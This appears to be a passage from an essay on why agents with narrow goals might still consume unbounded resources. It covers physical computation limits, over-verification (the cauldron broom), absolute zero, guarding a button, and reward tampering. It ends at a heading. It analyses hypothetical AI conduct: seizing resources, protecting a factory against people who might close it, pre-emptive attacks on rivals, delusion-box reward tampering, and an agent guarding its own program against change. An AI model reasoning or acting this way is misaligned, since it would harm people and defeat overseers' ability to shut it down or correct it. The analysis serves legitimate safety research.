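Physicists disagree about how firmly the bound is established. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) calls it a conjecture and notes that there are many counterexamples if E includes only the energy of the fields inside a boundary. Bekenstein generally insisted on counting the whole system, including whatever maintains the boundary, but the radius of the whole system is then hard to define. *How does the entropy/information bound work?* (Bekenstein, 2004) defends the bound for complete systems whose own gravity is weak, and explains what prevents several supposed counterexamples from having too many states. *The emergence of time* (2019) claims a rigorous general proof, using entropy and energy defined relative to empty space.

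The dispute makes little difference to an agent filling a room with memory, because the agent would reach other limits much sooner. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that one kilogram of matter in one litre could store about 2 × 10^31 bits, while the Bekenstein bound allows about 10^42. Reaching even Lloyd's figure would require turning all the matter into radiation at more than half a billion degrees. In *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems*, Bekenstein (2014) conceded that a bound much tighter than the best-known alternative was still too loose to be useful for planning a computer memory.

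### Operations per second

Lloyd's estimate comes from a study of how fast a computer could possibly run. In quantum mechanics, a system needs time to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, and the more energy it has, the less time it needs. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, used this result to show that a computer with energy E can perform at most

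2E/πħ

logical operations per second. One kilogram has an energy of mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a limit of about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't help, because each then has less energy and runs more slowly.

This formula doesn't include the computer's volume, so a fixed space limits the rate only by limiting how much energy fits inside. At the black-hole limit, the 5 m sphere could perform no more than about 2 × 10^78 operations per second. Lloyd warned that nobody may ever reach limits of this kind. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives stricter limits for his one-kilogram computer, a thousand times lower for parallel computation and a billion times lower for serial computation.

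Near the black-hole limit, the score also depends on where the clock measuring each second is, because gravity makes a very massive computer run slower as seen from far away. Earley calculates that a solid sphere on the verge of collapse would appear to run at about 17 per cent of its local speed, and a thin shell of the same mass and radius at about a third. If the score uses a distant clock, the agent may do better by using less mass and arranging it as a shell.

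The computer overheats long before any of this matters. Ordinary computers constantly discard information, for example when they overwrite a stored number. Rolf Landauer showed that discarding one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, and Earley puts the heat from conventional computers at around 10^8 times this minimum. To keep running, a computer must lose heat as fast as it produces it.

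A cube 10 m on a side just encloses the sphere of 5 m radius and has a surface of 600 square metres. A perfectly black surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. This value also follows from the constants and the radiation formula in Lloyd's paper. The table shows how much heat the cube can radiate into cold, empty space, and how many bits it can then erase per second if each erasure uses only Landauer's minimum energy.

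| Surface temperature | Heat radiated | Bits erased per second, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 275 kW | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 K | 34 MW | 4 × 10^27 |
| 3,000 K | 2.8 GW | 1 × 10^29 |

These figures are illustrative and generous. In surroundings at 300 K, the first cube would absorb as much radiation as it emitted, so it would lose no net heat. Running hotter also increases erasure less than the heat column suggests. Between the first row and the last, the cube radiates 10,000 times as much heat but erases only 1,000 times as many bits, because each erasure takes ten times as much energy.

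For comparison, Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10^40 operations per second. The cube would hold a million kilograms of matter as dense as water, which could perform 10^46 operations per second. If each operation erased a bit, heat would limit a room-temperature cube to about 10^26, a factor of 10^20 lower.

The agent can raise that limit by building outside the home region. It can pump coolant through the cube and release the heat elsewhere, but radiating one gigawatt at 300 K takes about 2.2 square kilometres of surface, some 3,600 times the surface of the cube. The agent also has to generate that gigawatt. A goal about the speed of one computer can therefore require a power station and a field of radiators, even though neither directly adds to the score.

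Earley shows that any given technology still has a limit. If pipes and cables can carry only so much power through each square metre, the most they can carry in total is that limit multiplied by the area of the smallest convex surface around the computer. Folding the surface or adding fins inside that boundary doesn't help, because the heat still has to cross it. The greatest possible rate for conventional computers therefore grows with surface area instead of volume.

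### Computers that discard nothing

A computer can avoid the minimum heat set by Landauer's principle by using only reversible operations, which keep enough information to run backwards. In principle it could then produce no heat, but in practice errors occur, and correcting them means discarding information. Lloyd calculates that his one-kilogram computer, running at full speed, could make no more than about one error in ten billion operations without overheating. Even at that error rate, energy would have to flow through it at 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output. He concludes that such a machine would have to run below its maximum speed.

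*A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022) and Earley find that a reversible computer's lowest achievable heat per operation is proportional to its speed, so running more slowly helps. If N processing elements each run at speed s, their total output is proportional to N × s, but their total heat is proportional to N × s². To double the output of a room already full of hardware, the agent has to supply four times the power and remove four times the heat.

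Adding power and cooling therefore brings diminishing returns, but it keeps helping until some other limit stops the computer from going faster. The same relation means that a reversible computer's best possible rate grows as √(area × volume), since a larger room has more elements but relatively less surface for cooling. Doubling the radius multiplies the rate by about 5.7, compared with 4 for a conventional computer and 8 if heat were no obstacle. Earley adds that random damage throughout the volume, such as radioactive decay, also has to be repaired, and that in a large enough computer these repairs cancel the advantage over conventional computers.

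### Everything ever made there

A running total can keep rising after the stock and the rate have both reached their limits. Suppose the warehouse agent is scored on how many diamonds anyone has ever made in the warehouse. When the building is full, the agent can move the diamonds outside and make more, because the ones it removed still count. If carbon is scarce, it can burn the finished diamonds and press the same carbon into new ones. The amount of diamond in the building never exceeds its earlier maximum, but each cycle raises the score by the same amount and uses up energy.

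The highest possible rate limits how fast a running total can rise, but not how high it can eventually go. Energy for another batch of diamonds is as useful after a million batches as after the first. Because the returns don't diminish, the agent has no stopping point as long as each batch adds more to the score than making it subtracts.

Counting only paperclips made in one room doesn't limit how long production can continue, so the total can be far larger than the number that fits in the room. Packed solid, the 5 m sphere holds about four billion one-gram paperclips. Arbital supposes, for the sake of argument, that the stars within reach could supply enough material for 10^55. A factory in the sphere that made a billion paperclips every second, and moved them all out, would need about 3 × 10^38 years to make that many. A factory of this size could easily run out of time before it ran out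 of material.

An agent that maximises a running total may also use energy differently from one that maximises a rate. With reversible computers, halving the speed halves the energy per operation, so the same store of energy powers twice as many operations and lasts four times as long. An agent scored on operations per second therefore has a reason to burn its fuel quickly, while one scored on total operations has a reason to gather the same fuel, store it and use it slowly. The slower agent might look economical to its neighbours, but it would have just as much reason to take their fuel.

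The total remains finite if time and energy are finite. Lloyd applied his limits to the whole universe in *Computational capacity of the universe*. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) reports his result that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits so far. A designer can impose a much lower limit with a deadline. In one year, the 10 m cube at room temperature could erase at most about 3 × 10^33 bits if it shed heat only by radiating from its own surface. But the agent could raise that figure by building more power stations and radiators outside the cube during the year.

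## Certainty and exactness that can be approached but never reached

An expected-utility maximiser can find a use for more resources even when its goal, unlike accumulating diamonds, looks as if it could be finished. If the goal is to fill a cauldron, more water doesn't make a full cauldron any fuller. But the agent maximises the probability that the cauldron is full, and that probability can keep rising after the water reaches the brim.

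### Filling one cauldron

The example comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broomstick to fetch water and then can't make it stop. Yudkowsky (2016), in *AI Alignment*, turned the broomstick into an agent with only two possible scores:

U = 1 if the cauldron is full, and U = 0 if it is empty

*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017), a talk given at Google, uses the same function. The broom scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise, rather than a point for each bucket, which would plainly reward overfilling. As with the single diamond earlier, the expected utility of a plan is then just its probability of success. The maximiser therefore prefers a plan with a 99.99 per cent chance of a full cauldron to one with a 99.9 per cent chance, even if the extra certainty takes far more work. Soares expects the broom to keep fetching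 pails in case the cauldron has a leak, or in case "full" means the water must stand slightly above the brim.

This can happen even if the broom isn't a perfect maximiser. In Soares's slides, *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, the broom chooses by "sorta-argmax", meaning it searches for a high-scoring action but doesn't have time to evaluate every one. If the broom finds two plans and can tell that one is slightly more certain to succeed, it still picks that one.

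Yudkowsky separates this from another fault in the broom's utility function, that it leaves out nearly everything Mickey cares about. He sketches a human version that also subtracts 10 if the workshop floods and 1,000 if someone gets killed, and adds 0.2 if the result is funny. A broom using that version would gain 0.0009 by going from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent certainty, so it would refuse any method with more than about a 1 in 11,000 chance of causing a flood or about a 1 in a million chance of killing someone. But it would still take every extra step that carried none of the listed penalties, including buying up all the cameras in the country to watch the water.

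### Why the probability stays below 1

Cromwell's rule is that a reasoner should never give a factual claim a probability of exactly 1 or 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. No evidence can change a probability of exactly 1, so a reasoner who starts there can never correct an error.

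A reasoner whose probability for a claim starts below 1 never reaches 1. Suppose the broom gives a 99.9 per cent probability to the cauldron's being full, which is odds of 999 to 1. It then reads "full" on a gauge that is a hundred times as likely to show this when the cauldron is full as when it isn't. The odds rise to 99,900 to 1, or about 99.999 per cent. Certainty would require infinite odds, which no finite set of readings can produce. The broom's cameras might be faulty, or its memory of having looked might be wrong. Even an agent whose only goal is to print ten correct digits of pi can suspect that its hardware made an arithmetical error.

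Cromwell's rule keeps the probability below 1, but the broom will keep working only if some action would raise the probability further. The rule also applies to accidents, so the broom must give some probability to cracking the cauldron with the next bucket. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the cauldron isn't full and a 1 in 100,000 chance that another bucket would break it, pouring is worthwhile. Once the first probability falls below the second, the broom has to stop pouring and look for something safer. The unlimited use of resources in the example therefore depends on the empirical assumption that a sufficiently inventive and well-equipped agent can always find another step that helps slightly more than it harms.

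### Checking thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom describes an agent that wants 32 paperclips and sees no relevant drawback to acquiring resources. After making the paperclips, it would use those resources to test whether there really are 32 and whether they meet the specification. It would then run a second batch of tests, and a third, and acquire more resources to run still more. Bostrom expects the benefits of further testing to diminish steeply, but the agent would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

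The argument depends on Bostrom's remark, in parentheses, that the agent would "take corrective action" if necessary. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a batch is faulty, and an inspection catches nine faults out of ten without false alarms. If the agent can repair what it finds, inspecting reduces the chance of a faulty batch to 1 in 10,000. If it can't, the chance stays at 1 in 1,000. The inspection would make the agent either more confident of success or certain of failure, but weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average out to what it already believed. In a separate note, Bostrom gives the general rule that information has no value to an agent if it will never affect the agent's decisions. This holds when the agent doesn't value knowledge for its own sake.

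*Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says in its summary that an agent that has apparently made its ten paperclips always does better by becoming more certain that it has made them than by doing nothing. This is true only if the agent could still do something about a mistake, a condition the notes leave out.

An agent also has more reason to measure if its goal is exactly 32 paperclips than if its goal is at least 32. Suppose each paperclip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being defective, independently of the others. An agent that makes 32 has about a 3 per cent chance of falling short. If the goal is at least 32 good ones, one spare reduces this to about 0.05 per cent and a second spare to about 0.0006 per cent, without any inspection. If the goal is exactly 32 good ones, a spare spoils the count unless one of the 33 is defective,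 so the agent has to inspect them to find out.

Bostrom's argument is about an agent that compares plans by expected utility and has a general enough picture of the world to see that "make 32 and inspect them" is one of its plans. It doesn't apply to a program that checks only what its programmer told it to check, such as a script that multiplies two numbers and doesn't go back over its answer. It also doesn't apply to an agent whose search never turns up the idea of an inspection.

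### Nine checks, and what they have in common

Suppose, for illustration, that a finished job certainly contains a fault and that each check has a 90% chance of finding and repairing it, independently of the other checks. After one check, the chance that the fault remains is 1 in 10, and after nine it is one in a billion. If each check uses up a trillionth of the agent's maximum utility, the twelfth check still raises expected utility but the thirteenth lowers it. The agent therefore stops after twelve checks, which pose little threat to anyone nearby.

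But real checks are seldom independent. If they all rely on the same camera, a fault in that camera makes them all fail. Suppose the chance of some shared fault like this is one in a million.

| Number of checks | Chance of error, fully independent checks | Chance of error, with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a million |
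| 9 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| 12 | 1 in a trillion | about 1 in a million |

More checks of the same kind can't reduce the chance of error below the chance of the shared fault. After about seven checks, the agent gains more by making that fault less likely. Reducing its chance tenfold, to one in ten million, gains the agent nine ten-millionths of its maximum utility. If each unit of resources used still reduces utility by a trillionth of the maximum, the agent will use up to 900,000 units for this, after using only about a dozen on ordinary checks. The next tenfold reduction justifies up to 90,000 units. All such improvements together can't justify more than a million units, because the agent has only a millionth of its maximum utility left to gain. If using resources doesn't reduce utility, that limit disappears.

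Lowering the floor usually means building something of a new kind. A second camera of the same make may share the first one's defect, so the agent tries scales under the cauldron. If the same computer reads both, the agent needs another computer, preferably with a different design and a separate power supply. Soares describes how NASA has three independent teams write software from the same engineering specification, then resolves disagreements between the three versions by majority vote. If each version goes wrong once in 1,000 cases, independently, the majority goes wrong about three times in a million. But a mistake in the specification would affect all three versions, and removing it would take people who hadn't worked from that document.

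Checking for a shared cause of error can lead an agent to very odd projects. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent agent may assign significant probability to living in a computer simulation, which would cast doubt on all its instruments at once. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposes that an AI could test this by looking for shortcuts in the simulated physics, such as light rays that vanish after a fixed number of reflections. Another replies that the AI would first have to know what real physics looks like. An agent whose job is to fill one cauldron would have a reason to run such experiments if the results could change what it does about the cauldron. If it is instead unsure what its designer counts as "full", it can ask, which takes far fewer resources.

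The agent may also have doubts that no project can reduce. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it is being deceived undetectably, its probability of success can't rise above 1 minus a billionth. But it still gains by reducing its other doubts.

### A box at absolute zero

In these cases the cauldron may well be full, and the agent just can't be certain that it is. Physics makes other goals impossible to achieve completely, even for an agent that makes no mistakes. One is to cool the contents of a box to absolute zero, which means putting them in their lowest-energy state, called the ground state, with no chance of finding them in any other.

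In 1912 the chemist Walther Nernst stated the unattainability principle, the most widely accepted form of the third law of thermodynamics, which rules out reaching absolute zero in a finite time and a finite number of steps. For a century the evidence for it came from particular cooling methods that became less effective as the temperature fell. Masanes and Oppenheim (2017), in *A general derivation and quantification of the third law of thermodynamics*, derived it for any cooling process that conserves energy and is reversible at the microscopic level. Even with complete control over every particle in the surroundings, reaching absolute zero requires an infinite volume of surroundings to absorb the heat, infinite work in the worst case, or both.

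They also turned this into a limit on speed. A machine can reach only so much of the bath in a given time and can put only so much work into it. If the bath consists of radiation, and if both the machine's reach and its worst-case work grow in proportion to the time t, the lowest attainable temperature satisfies

T_final ≥ constant / t⁷

By this bound, a temperature ten times lower could take as little as 39 per cent more time, because 1.39⁷ is about 10. The volume of bath within the machine's reach grows as t³, so the machine would use 2.7 times as much bath. A temperature a million times lower would take about 7 times as long and about 370 times as much bath. Actual machines would need more than these minimums. In an earlier version, *A derivation (and quantification) of the third law of thermodynamics* (2014), Masanes and Oppenheim called the scaling more benign than one might have feared,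 since modest extra resources may achieve a much lower temperature. This is less reassuring if an agent wants the lowest possible temperature, because the same scaling keeps extra resources useful for longer.

The heat has to leave the box, so the whole heat bath must be outside it. The colder the box gets, the larger the bath has to be. An agent that cares only about the temperature in one small box could therefore use an ever larger volume of space outside it.

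### How close a cold box gets

The 2014 version works through a simple method for a system with only two states, separated by an energy gap Δ. The agent puts the system in contact with a bath at temperature T and slowly raises the energy of the upper state by an amount w. The higher that state is, the less likely the system is to be in it. The agent then removes the system from the bath and lowers the upper state to where it started. The final temperature is

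T_final = T × Δ/(Δ + w)

For example, if the bath is at 300 K and Δ equals kT, where k is again Boltzmann's constant, the system starts with about a 27 per cent chance of being in the upper state. Raising that state by 20 kT reduces the chance to less than one in a billion, but the temperature is still about 14 K. For an agent scored on the probability of the ground state, each further 2.3 kT cuts the remaining chance of the upper state tenfold, so its returns diminish quickly. An agent scored on temperature has to roughly double w each time it halves the temperature. The two agents have almost the same goal in the same box, but the second can use far more resources.

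It is harder to be sure of the state of a large box of two-state systems than of a single one. If the box contains 10^25 systems, about as many as there are molecules in a glass of water, the agent has to raise the energy of each upper state by about 77 kT to be equally sure that every system is in its ground state.

The average work for each system stays below about a third of kT, however far the agent raises the upper state. But the work it would need if the system stayed in the upper state all the way up grows without limit, so the agent has to hold a reserve that it will almost never use. Somebody measuring its average consumption could easily underestimate how much energy it had reason to collect.

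Later work added control complexity to the resources that can substitute for one another. Taranto, Bakhshinezhad and colleagues (2021), in *Landauer vs. Nernst*, showed that an agent can cool a system perfectly with finite average energy and in finite time if control complexity is infinite. Roughly, this means the cooling machine needs so many different energy gaps that they approach a continuous range. The minimum heat released into the surroundings is then the finite amount set by Landauer's principle. With finite control complexity, either energy or time must grow without limit. If the machine runs only on heat, energy can't substitute for the other two, so either time or complexity must be infinite. *Quantum Thermodynamics* (2024) loosely explains infinite complexity as a way to do in parallel what would otherwise take forever.

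Taranto and colleagues left open how much faster cooling becomes when the agent has, say, twice as much energy. *Time-cost-error trade-off relation in thermodynamics* (2024) partly answers this for finite resources by setting lower limits on the error and temperature achievable with a given time and thermodynamic cost.

An agent that tried to reach the ground state by measuring a system's energy instead of cooling it might also need unlimited resources. If the measurement finds the lowest value, the system is in its ground state, but *Open Quantum Systems* (2026) argues, without claiming a proof, that measuring energy with no uncertainty would take an infinite time. Taranto and colleagues also point out that an ideal measurement requires a perfectly prepared state to begin with, so an agent would need something at absolute zero to verify perfectly that anything else was too.

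If every reduction in temperature improves the score, the agent always has a use for more resources. If the score is instead 1 at exactly absolute zero and 0 at any other temperature, an agent certain of the third law would give every finite plan an expected utility of zero, and would have no reason to prefer cooling the box to leaving it alone. But an agent that follows Cromwell's rule isn't certain of the third law. *Finite-Time Processes In Quantum Thermodynamics* (2024) notes that nobody has yet proved it as generally as the second law. Masanes and Oppenheim's proof requires a bath that gets hotter as it takes in energy, and their 2014 version treats black holes as an exception. With nothing else to gain, the agent could have a reason to use everything it had to look for a loophole in the third law.

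### Why people stop checking

People seldom keep using resources just to become more certain that a task is done. Someone leaving the house may go back once to check that the door is locked, but probably won't spend the rest of the day checking it. One name for a machine's failure to stop checking is the over-verification problem. Studying why people don't have this problem may suggest how to prevent it in machines.

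People stop rechecking a door partly because they have many aims and limited time, and rechecking takes time from their other aims. They also care about things that unlimited checking would destroy, such as forests. In many cases they don't maximise at all. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* cites the economist Herbert Simon's view that people accept an answer that is good enough and move on to the next problem. Acceptance thresholds for machines work on this principle. Boredom also helps people stop. Soares agrees that a person told to keep searching for better actions would get bored, but notes that a programmer can write a search that boredom never interrupts.

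The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in the same reading-group notes, attributes fears of AI domination to projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something. The cauldron example is consistent with this. Like Bostrom's taxpayers, the broom needs no urge of its own. It takes over the workshop only because doing so makes a full cauldron slightly more likely.

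Another commenter objects that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising. This is a good reason to expect that companies wouldn't want such a machine and would switch it off if they got one by accident. Refusing to pay limits what the machine can obtain while somebody else controls the supply, but the machine's goal would still give it a reason to get more electricity.

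### Whether other aims would stop a machine

Competing aims would reduce the checking of any one result. Suppose the broom also wants as many candles as possible, and each unit of resources makes one candle, which it values at a trillionth of a full cauldron. Every unit used to check the cauldron now means one candle fewer. If the checks are independent, the broom stops after twelve and uses everything else it can reach to make candles.

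Adding more aims doesn't limit resource use either if the machine can still doubt that it has achieved each one. A broom that wants a full cauldron, a swept floor and a lit fire can divide its resources among cameras to check all three. As long as more resources help at least one aim and harm none, the best plan uses everything available. An aim that favors leaving things alone, such as protecting unspoiled nature or using little energy, can reduce the total resources used. People have such aims, and a machine might acquire them from its designers or by luck in training, but a set of several aims won't necessarily include one of this kind.

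### Deadlines and yearly quotas

A deadline looks more promising, but it seems to remove the reason to gather resources only until the task is done. Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and argues that it would be irrational for it to improve itself or gather resources first, since that would delay the milk. After the delivery, the machine can still be unsure whether it bought the right carton or took it to the right house. If it made a mistake, it can make another delivery, and the sooner it discovers the mistake the better. So it has a reason to check, and "as soon as possible" sets no point at which it should stop.

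If the goal is instead to deliver the milk within ten minutes, the machine has either succeeded or failed when the time is up, and nothing it learns afterward can change the outcome. By Bostrom's rule about information, further checking is then worth nothing. The deadline also leaves little time to build anything large.

Even so, the machine can't be completely certain that the ten minutes are over. Its clock may be fast, and Taranto and colleagues list precise timekeeping among the things that depend on perfectly prepared states. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that time remains and a one-in-a-million chance that the milk is missing, a second carton could be worth up to 10^-15 of the machine's maximum utility. Almost any downside to the trip would outweigh that, but if there were none, the machine would still go back to the shop.

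A machine with a goal that repeats, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year, is never finished, but it also has future production to lose. Suppose that after thousands of recounts the chance of an error in this year's total is one in a trillion. Taking over the Earth to recount again could gain at most a trillionth of one year's success, and it might provoke people into destroying the factory. If there is a 1 per cent chance of losing a hundred years of production, the expected loss is one year, a trillion times the possible gain.

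This is a strong argument against seizing resources to recount paperclips, and it doesn't depend much on the exact figures. Cromwell's rule even supports it, since the machine can never be certain that a takeover would succeed. The argument is weaker against quieter methods that provoke less resistance, such as buying computers or mining an asteroid nobody wants. It also assumes that the factory is safe if the machine does nothing. If people might close the factory anyway, the machine has to compare the risk of acting with the risk of leaving them free to do so, and protecting the factory could benefit it far more than another recount would.

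## Keeping the region as it is for longer and against more threats

An agent that wants one button pressed for as long as possible gains only by making the pressing last, not by packing more into its home region. According to Arbital, such an agent would build fortresses around the button, along with energy stores to sustain them and repair the button. Some of this is upkeep, which the button would need even if nothing ever came near it, and the rest is defence against whatever might. Defence can require a lot of resources almost at once, whereas upkeep requires very little for a very long time.

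### The upkeep of one button

Suppose the machinery holding the button down needs 1 kW, about as much as a small electric heater. Over 5 billion years it would use about 1.6 × 10^20 joules, which by E = mc² is the energy in less than two tonnes of matter. Practical power sources convert only a small part of their fuel's mass into energy. Fusing hydrogen into helium, as the Sun does, converts about 0.7 per cent.

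| Time at 1 kW | Matter, if all of it becomes energy | Hydrogen, if it fuses into helium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.35 kg | 50 kg |
| 5 billion years | 1.8 tonnes | 250 tonnes |
| 10^30 years | 3.5 × 10^23 kg, about five Moons | 5 × 10^25 kg, about eight Earths |

One small cargo ship could carry enough hydrogen for five billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed. If the goal had an end date like that, the agent would soon have all the fuel it could use. Without an end date, each extra kilogram of matter fully converted to energy adds 2.8 million years, whether it is the first or the trillionth. A star as heavy as the Sun adds about 6 × 10^36 years. The goal requires little at any given moment, and its demand for fuel is unbounded only because it has no end date.

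The agent wouldn't burn most of this fuel until the very distant future, but it can't put off collecting it, because stars are using up their hydrogen and the expansion of the universe is carrying distant matter out of reach.

Fuel is also useless if something destroys the button first. Arbital measures this kind of goal in probability-years, meaning the expected number of years for which the button stays pressed. Suppose that in any year there is a small chance h that something destroys the button for good. With enough fuel for T years, the expected time is

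(1 − e^(−hT))/h

If h is one in a million, the result can't exceed a million years, however much fuel the agent has. Fuel for 10 million years, about 3.5 kg of fully converted matter, already gives 99.995 per cent of that. More fuel adds almost nothing until the agent reduces the yearly risk, whereas halving the risk adds nearly another million years. Five Moons of fuel would be worth collecting only if the yearly risk were around one in 10^30. So for most of the button's life, the agent gains more from making it safer than from storing more energy.

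### How long a fixed goal could last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that an institution run by machines could pursue a fixed goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. They argue that this is feasible but don't claim that it is likely.

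Supplying 1 kW for a trillion years would take only about 350 tonnes of matter, fully converted to energy. So over the longest period that Finnveden and colleagues thought plausible, finding enough energy for the button would be a minor problem compared with keeping the agent's goal intact and the button safe.

They rely on digital error correction to preserve the goal, since it can keep a stored description intact for millions or billions of years. But a machine that keeps learning might gradually stop pursuing the recorded goal, even if the record is perfect. To guard against this, they suggest that the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system whenever it faced a serious decision, or let many copies with slightly different histories vote.

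The institution could keep itself physically safe largely by storing copies of everything it needs in many places, so that only a worldwide disaster could stop it from rebuilding. A natural disaster could threaten all of human civilisation mainly by throwing up enough dust to block the Sun for a few years, and machines with another source of energy could survive that. When the Sun expands in a few billion years, the machines could move elsewhere.

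A local goal makes this harder. The agent can copy itself, its workshops and its fuel stores, but it can't keep a spare of a particular place. If the goal is about one particular button, a single accident there could make the goal permanently unachievable, so that button needs far more protection than any one of a thousand interchangeable buttons would. Taking the button off the Earth helps only if the region is defined to move with it. If a designer instead defines the region as a spot on the Earth's surface, however small, the agent has a reason to move the whole planet or shield it from the Sun.

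Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution would end only if usable resources ran out, a physical event disrupted the whole universe, or it met a more powerful alien civilisation. Extra resources could decide the outcome of a conflict with a rival civilisation, but they probably wouldn't help against a universe-wide event.

### Holding the region against a rival

A comet doesn't get stronger because somebody has prepared for it. A rival might, and even one that doesn't can be hard to guard against. One simple formula from the economics of conflict gives the chance of winning as

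a/(a + b)

where a is the agent's resources and b the rival's. An agent with the same resources as its rival has a 50 per cent chance of keeping its home region.

| Chance of keeping the region | Agent's resources, as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 |

Each extra nine in the probability of keeping the home region, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, takes about ten times the resources, as on the slower of the two curves of diminishing returns described earlier. The size of the region doesn't appear in the formula. The agent's button needs 1 kW, while humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. If power supply alone decided the contest, the agent would need about 2 × 10^16 watts, more than a tenth of all the sunlight that reaches the planet, to have a 99.9 per cent chance of holding the button against everyone on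 Earth.

These figures depend heavily on the formula. If each of the defender's units is worth ten of the attacker's, a 99.9 per cent chance of success takes about 100 times the rival's resources instead of 999. If the larger side's advantage grows faster, so that the chance is a²/(a² + b²), it takes about 32 times. The formula also assumes that the rival attacks. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that it ever will, the agent reaches 99.9 per cent with nine times the rival's resources, because it needs to win only nine attacks in ten. Very few people would fight over a button, but they might well fight an agent that was taking a tenth of their sunlight, so the agent's preparations could make an attack more likely.

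If a rival matches each increase, both sides grow and the chance stays at 50 per cent. Two agents that each wanted only one small room could use up a solar system this way.

### Rivals far away

The formula depends only on the ratio of a to b, so the agent gains as much from halving its rival's resources as from doubling its own. The further ahead the agent is, the better weakening the rival looks compared with gathering more. Suppose the agent has 999 units and the rival has 1, which leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the region. To halve that chance, the agent could gather another 1,000 units or destroy about half a unit of the rival's.

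An agent that wants to keep its region as it is for longer and against more threats has a reason to act in places that it doesn't care about and that have nothing it can use. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model had no such reason, because other regions could never threaten its own. A new settlement on a distant planet may be harmless now, but if it doubles in size every century, it will be about a thousand times as large after ten centuries. Stopping it at the start takes far fewer resources than matching it later. Finnveden and colleagues list what a dominant institution would have to prevent in order to stay dominant: other groups building weapons of mass destruction, growing to a similar strength, or leaving to colonise empty parts of space. They expect it could do this with few resources through surveillance, since its loyal machines would far outnumber everyone else.

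That conclusion applies to an institution that already has no serious competitor. An agent without such a lead has to consider that an attack might fail and turn a harmless neighbour into an enemy.

The expansion of the universe also limits how far away a pre-emptive attack makes sense. Some galaxies are so remote that the agent's ships could reach them but could not send a shipment back. If everyone travels at the same speed, a fleet that leaves such a galaxy after the ships arrive could not reach the button either, so destroying it would gain the agent nothing. But a fleet that left earlier could still be on its way, so the agent may need defences at home against galaxies it has no reason to attack.

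### Agents whose goal is their own reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes what happens and receives a number called the reward, and it learns which actions bring more reward. Its designers choose the reward to stand for something they want, such as a clean kitchen. But an agent that maximises expected reward has the reward as its goal rather than the clean kitchen, so it may often work against its designers. Because the reward is a number in one machine, an ideal reward maximiser has a local goal whatever job it does, and its home region may be no bigger than a memory cell.

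Such an agent could raise its score by changing the number directly or replacing the program that calculates it with one that always returns the maximum. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares this with experiments from the 1950s in which an electrode stimulated the pleasure centre of a rat's brain. People can easily see how tampering would produce reward, so the paper finds no principled reason why an advanced learning system couldn't see it too.

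Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied a very idealised agent with access to a "delusion box", a device that changes the agent's inputs in any way the agent chooses before they arrive. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let P be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and let r be the average reward it can earn honestly. Using the box brings an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it brings at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, once

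P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent switches by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box if it earns 0.5 honestly, and by the time it is 91 per cent sure if it earns 0.9 honestly.

Once an agent's reward is at its maximum, it can only stay there or fall. Ring and Orseau next let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In the case they analyse, the program can only be the original or a "simpleton" that sets its own inputs to zero. An agent that knows its environment fully then receives the maximum reward exactly as long as its original program survives. It therefore behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to survive, and it now has to protect its program instead of the button.

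Ring and Orseau argue this for a special case and think it reasonable to expect similar behaviour from agents that have to learn about their environment. Their argument doesn't show that the agent would seize anything. When discussing a related agent, they mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to find safety. Their reward agent also looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so at any moment it has no use for supplies that would last much longer than that.

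The same motive could be dangerous in an agent with a longer view. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, warn that if a reward maximiser took over the world and neutralised every intelligent threat to it, including people, it could give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its life. To avoid this, they propose making the agent care only about reward received within one episode in a sealed room.

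### How a goal about the world can shrink to a camera

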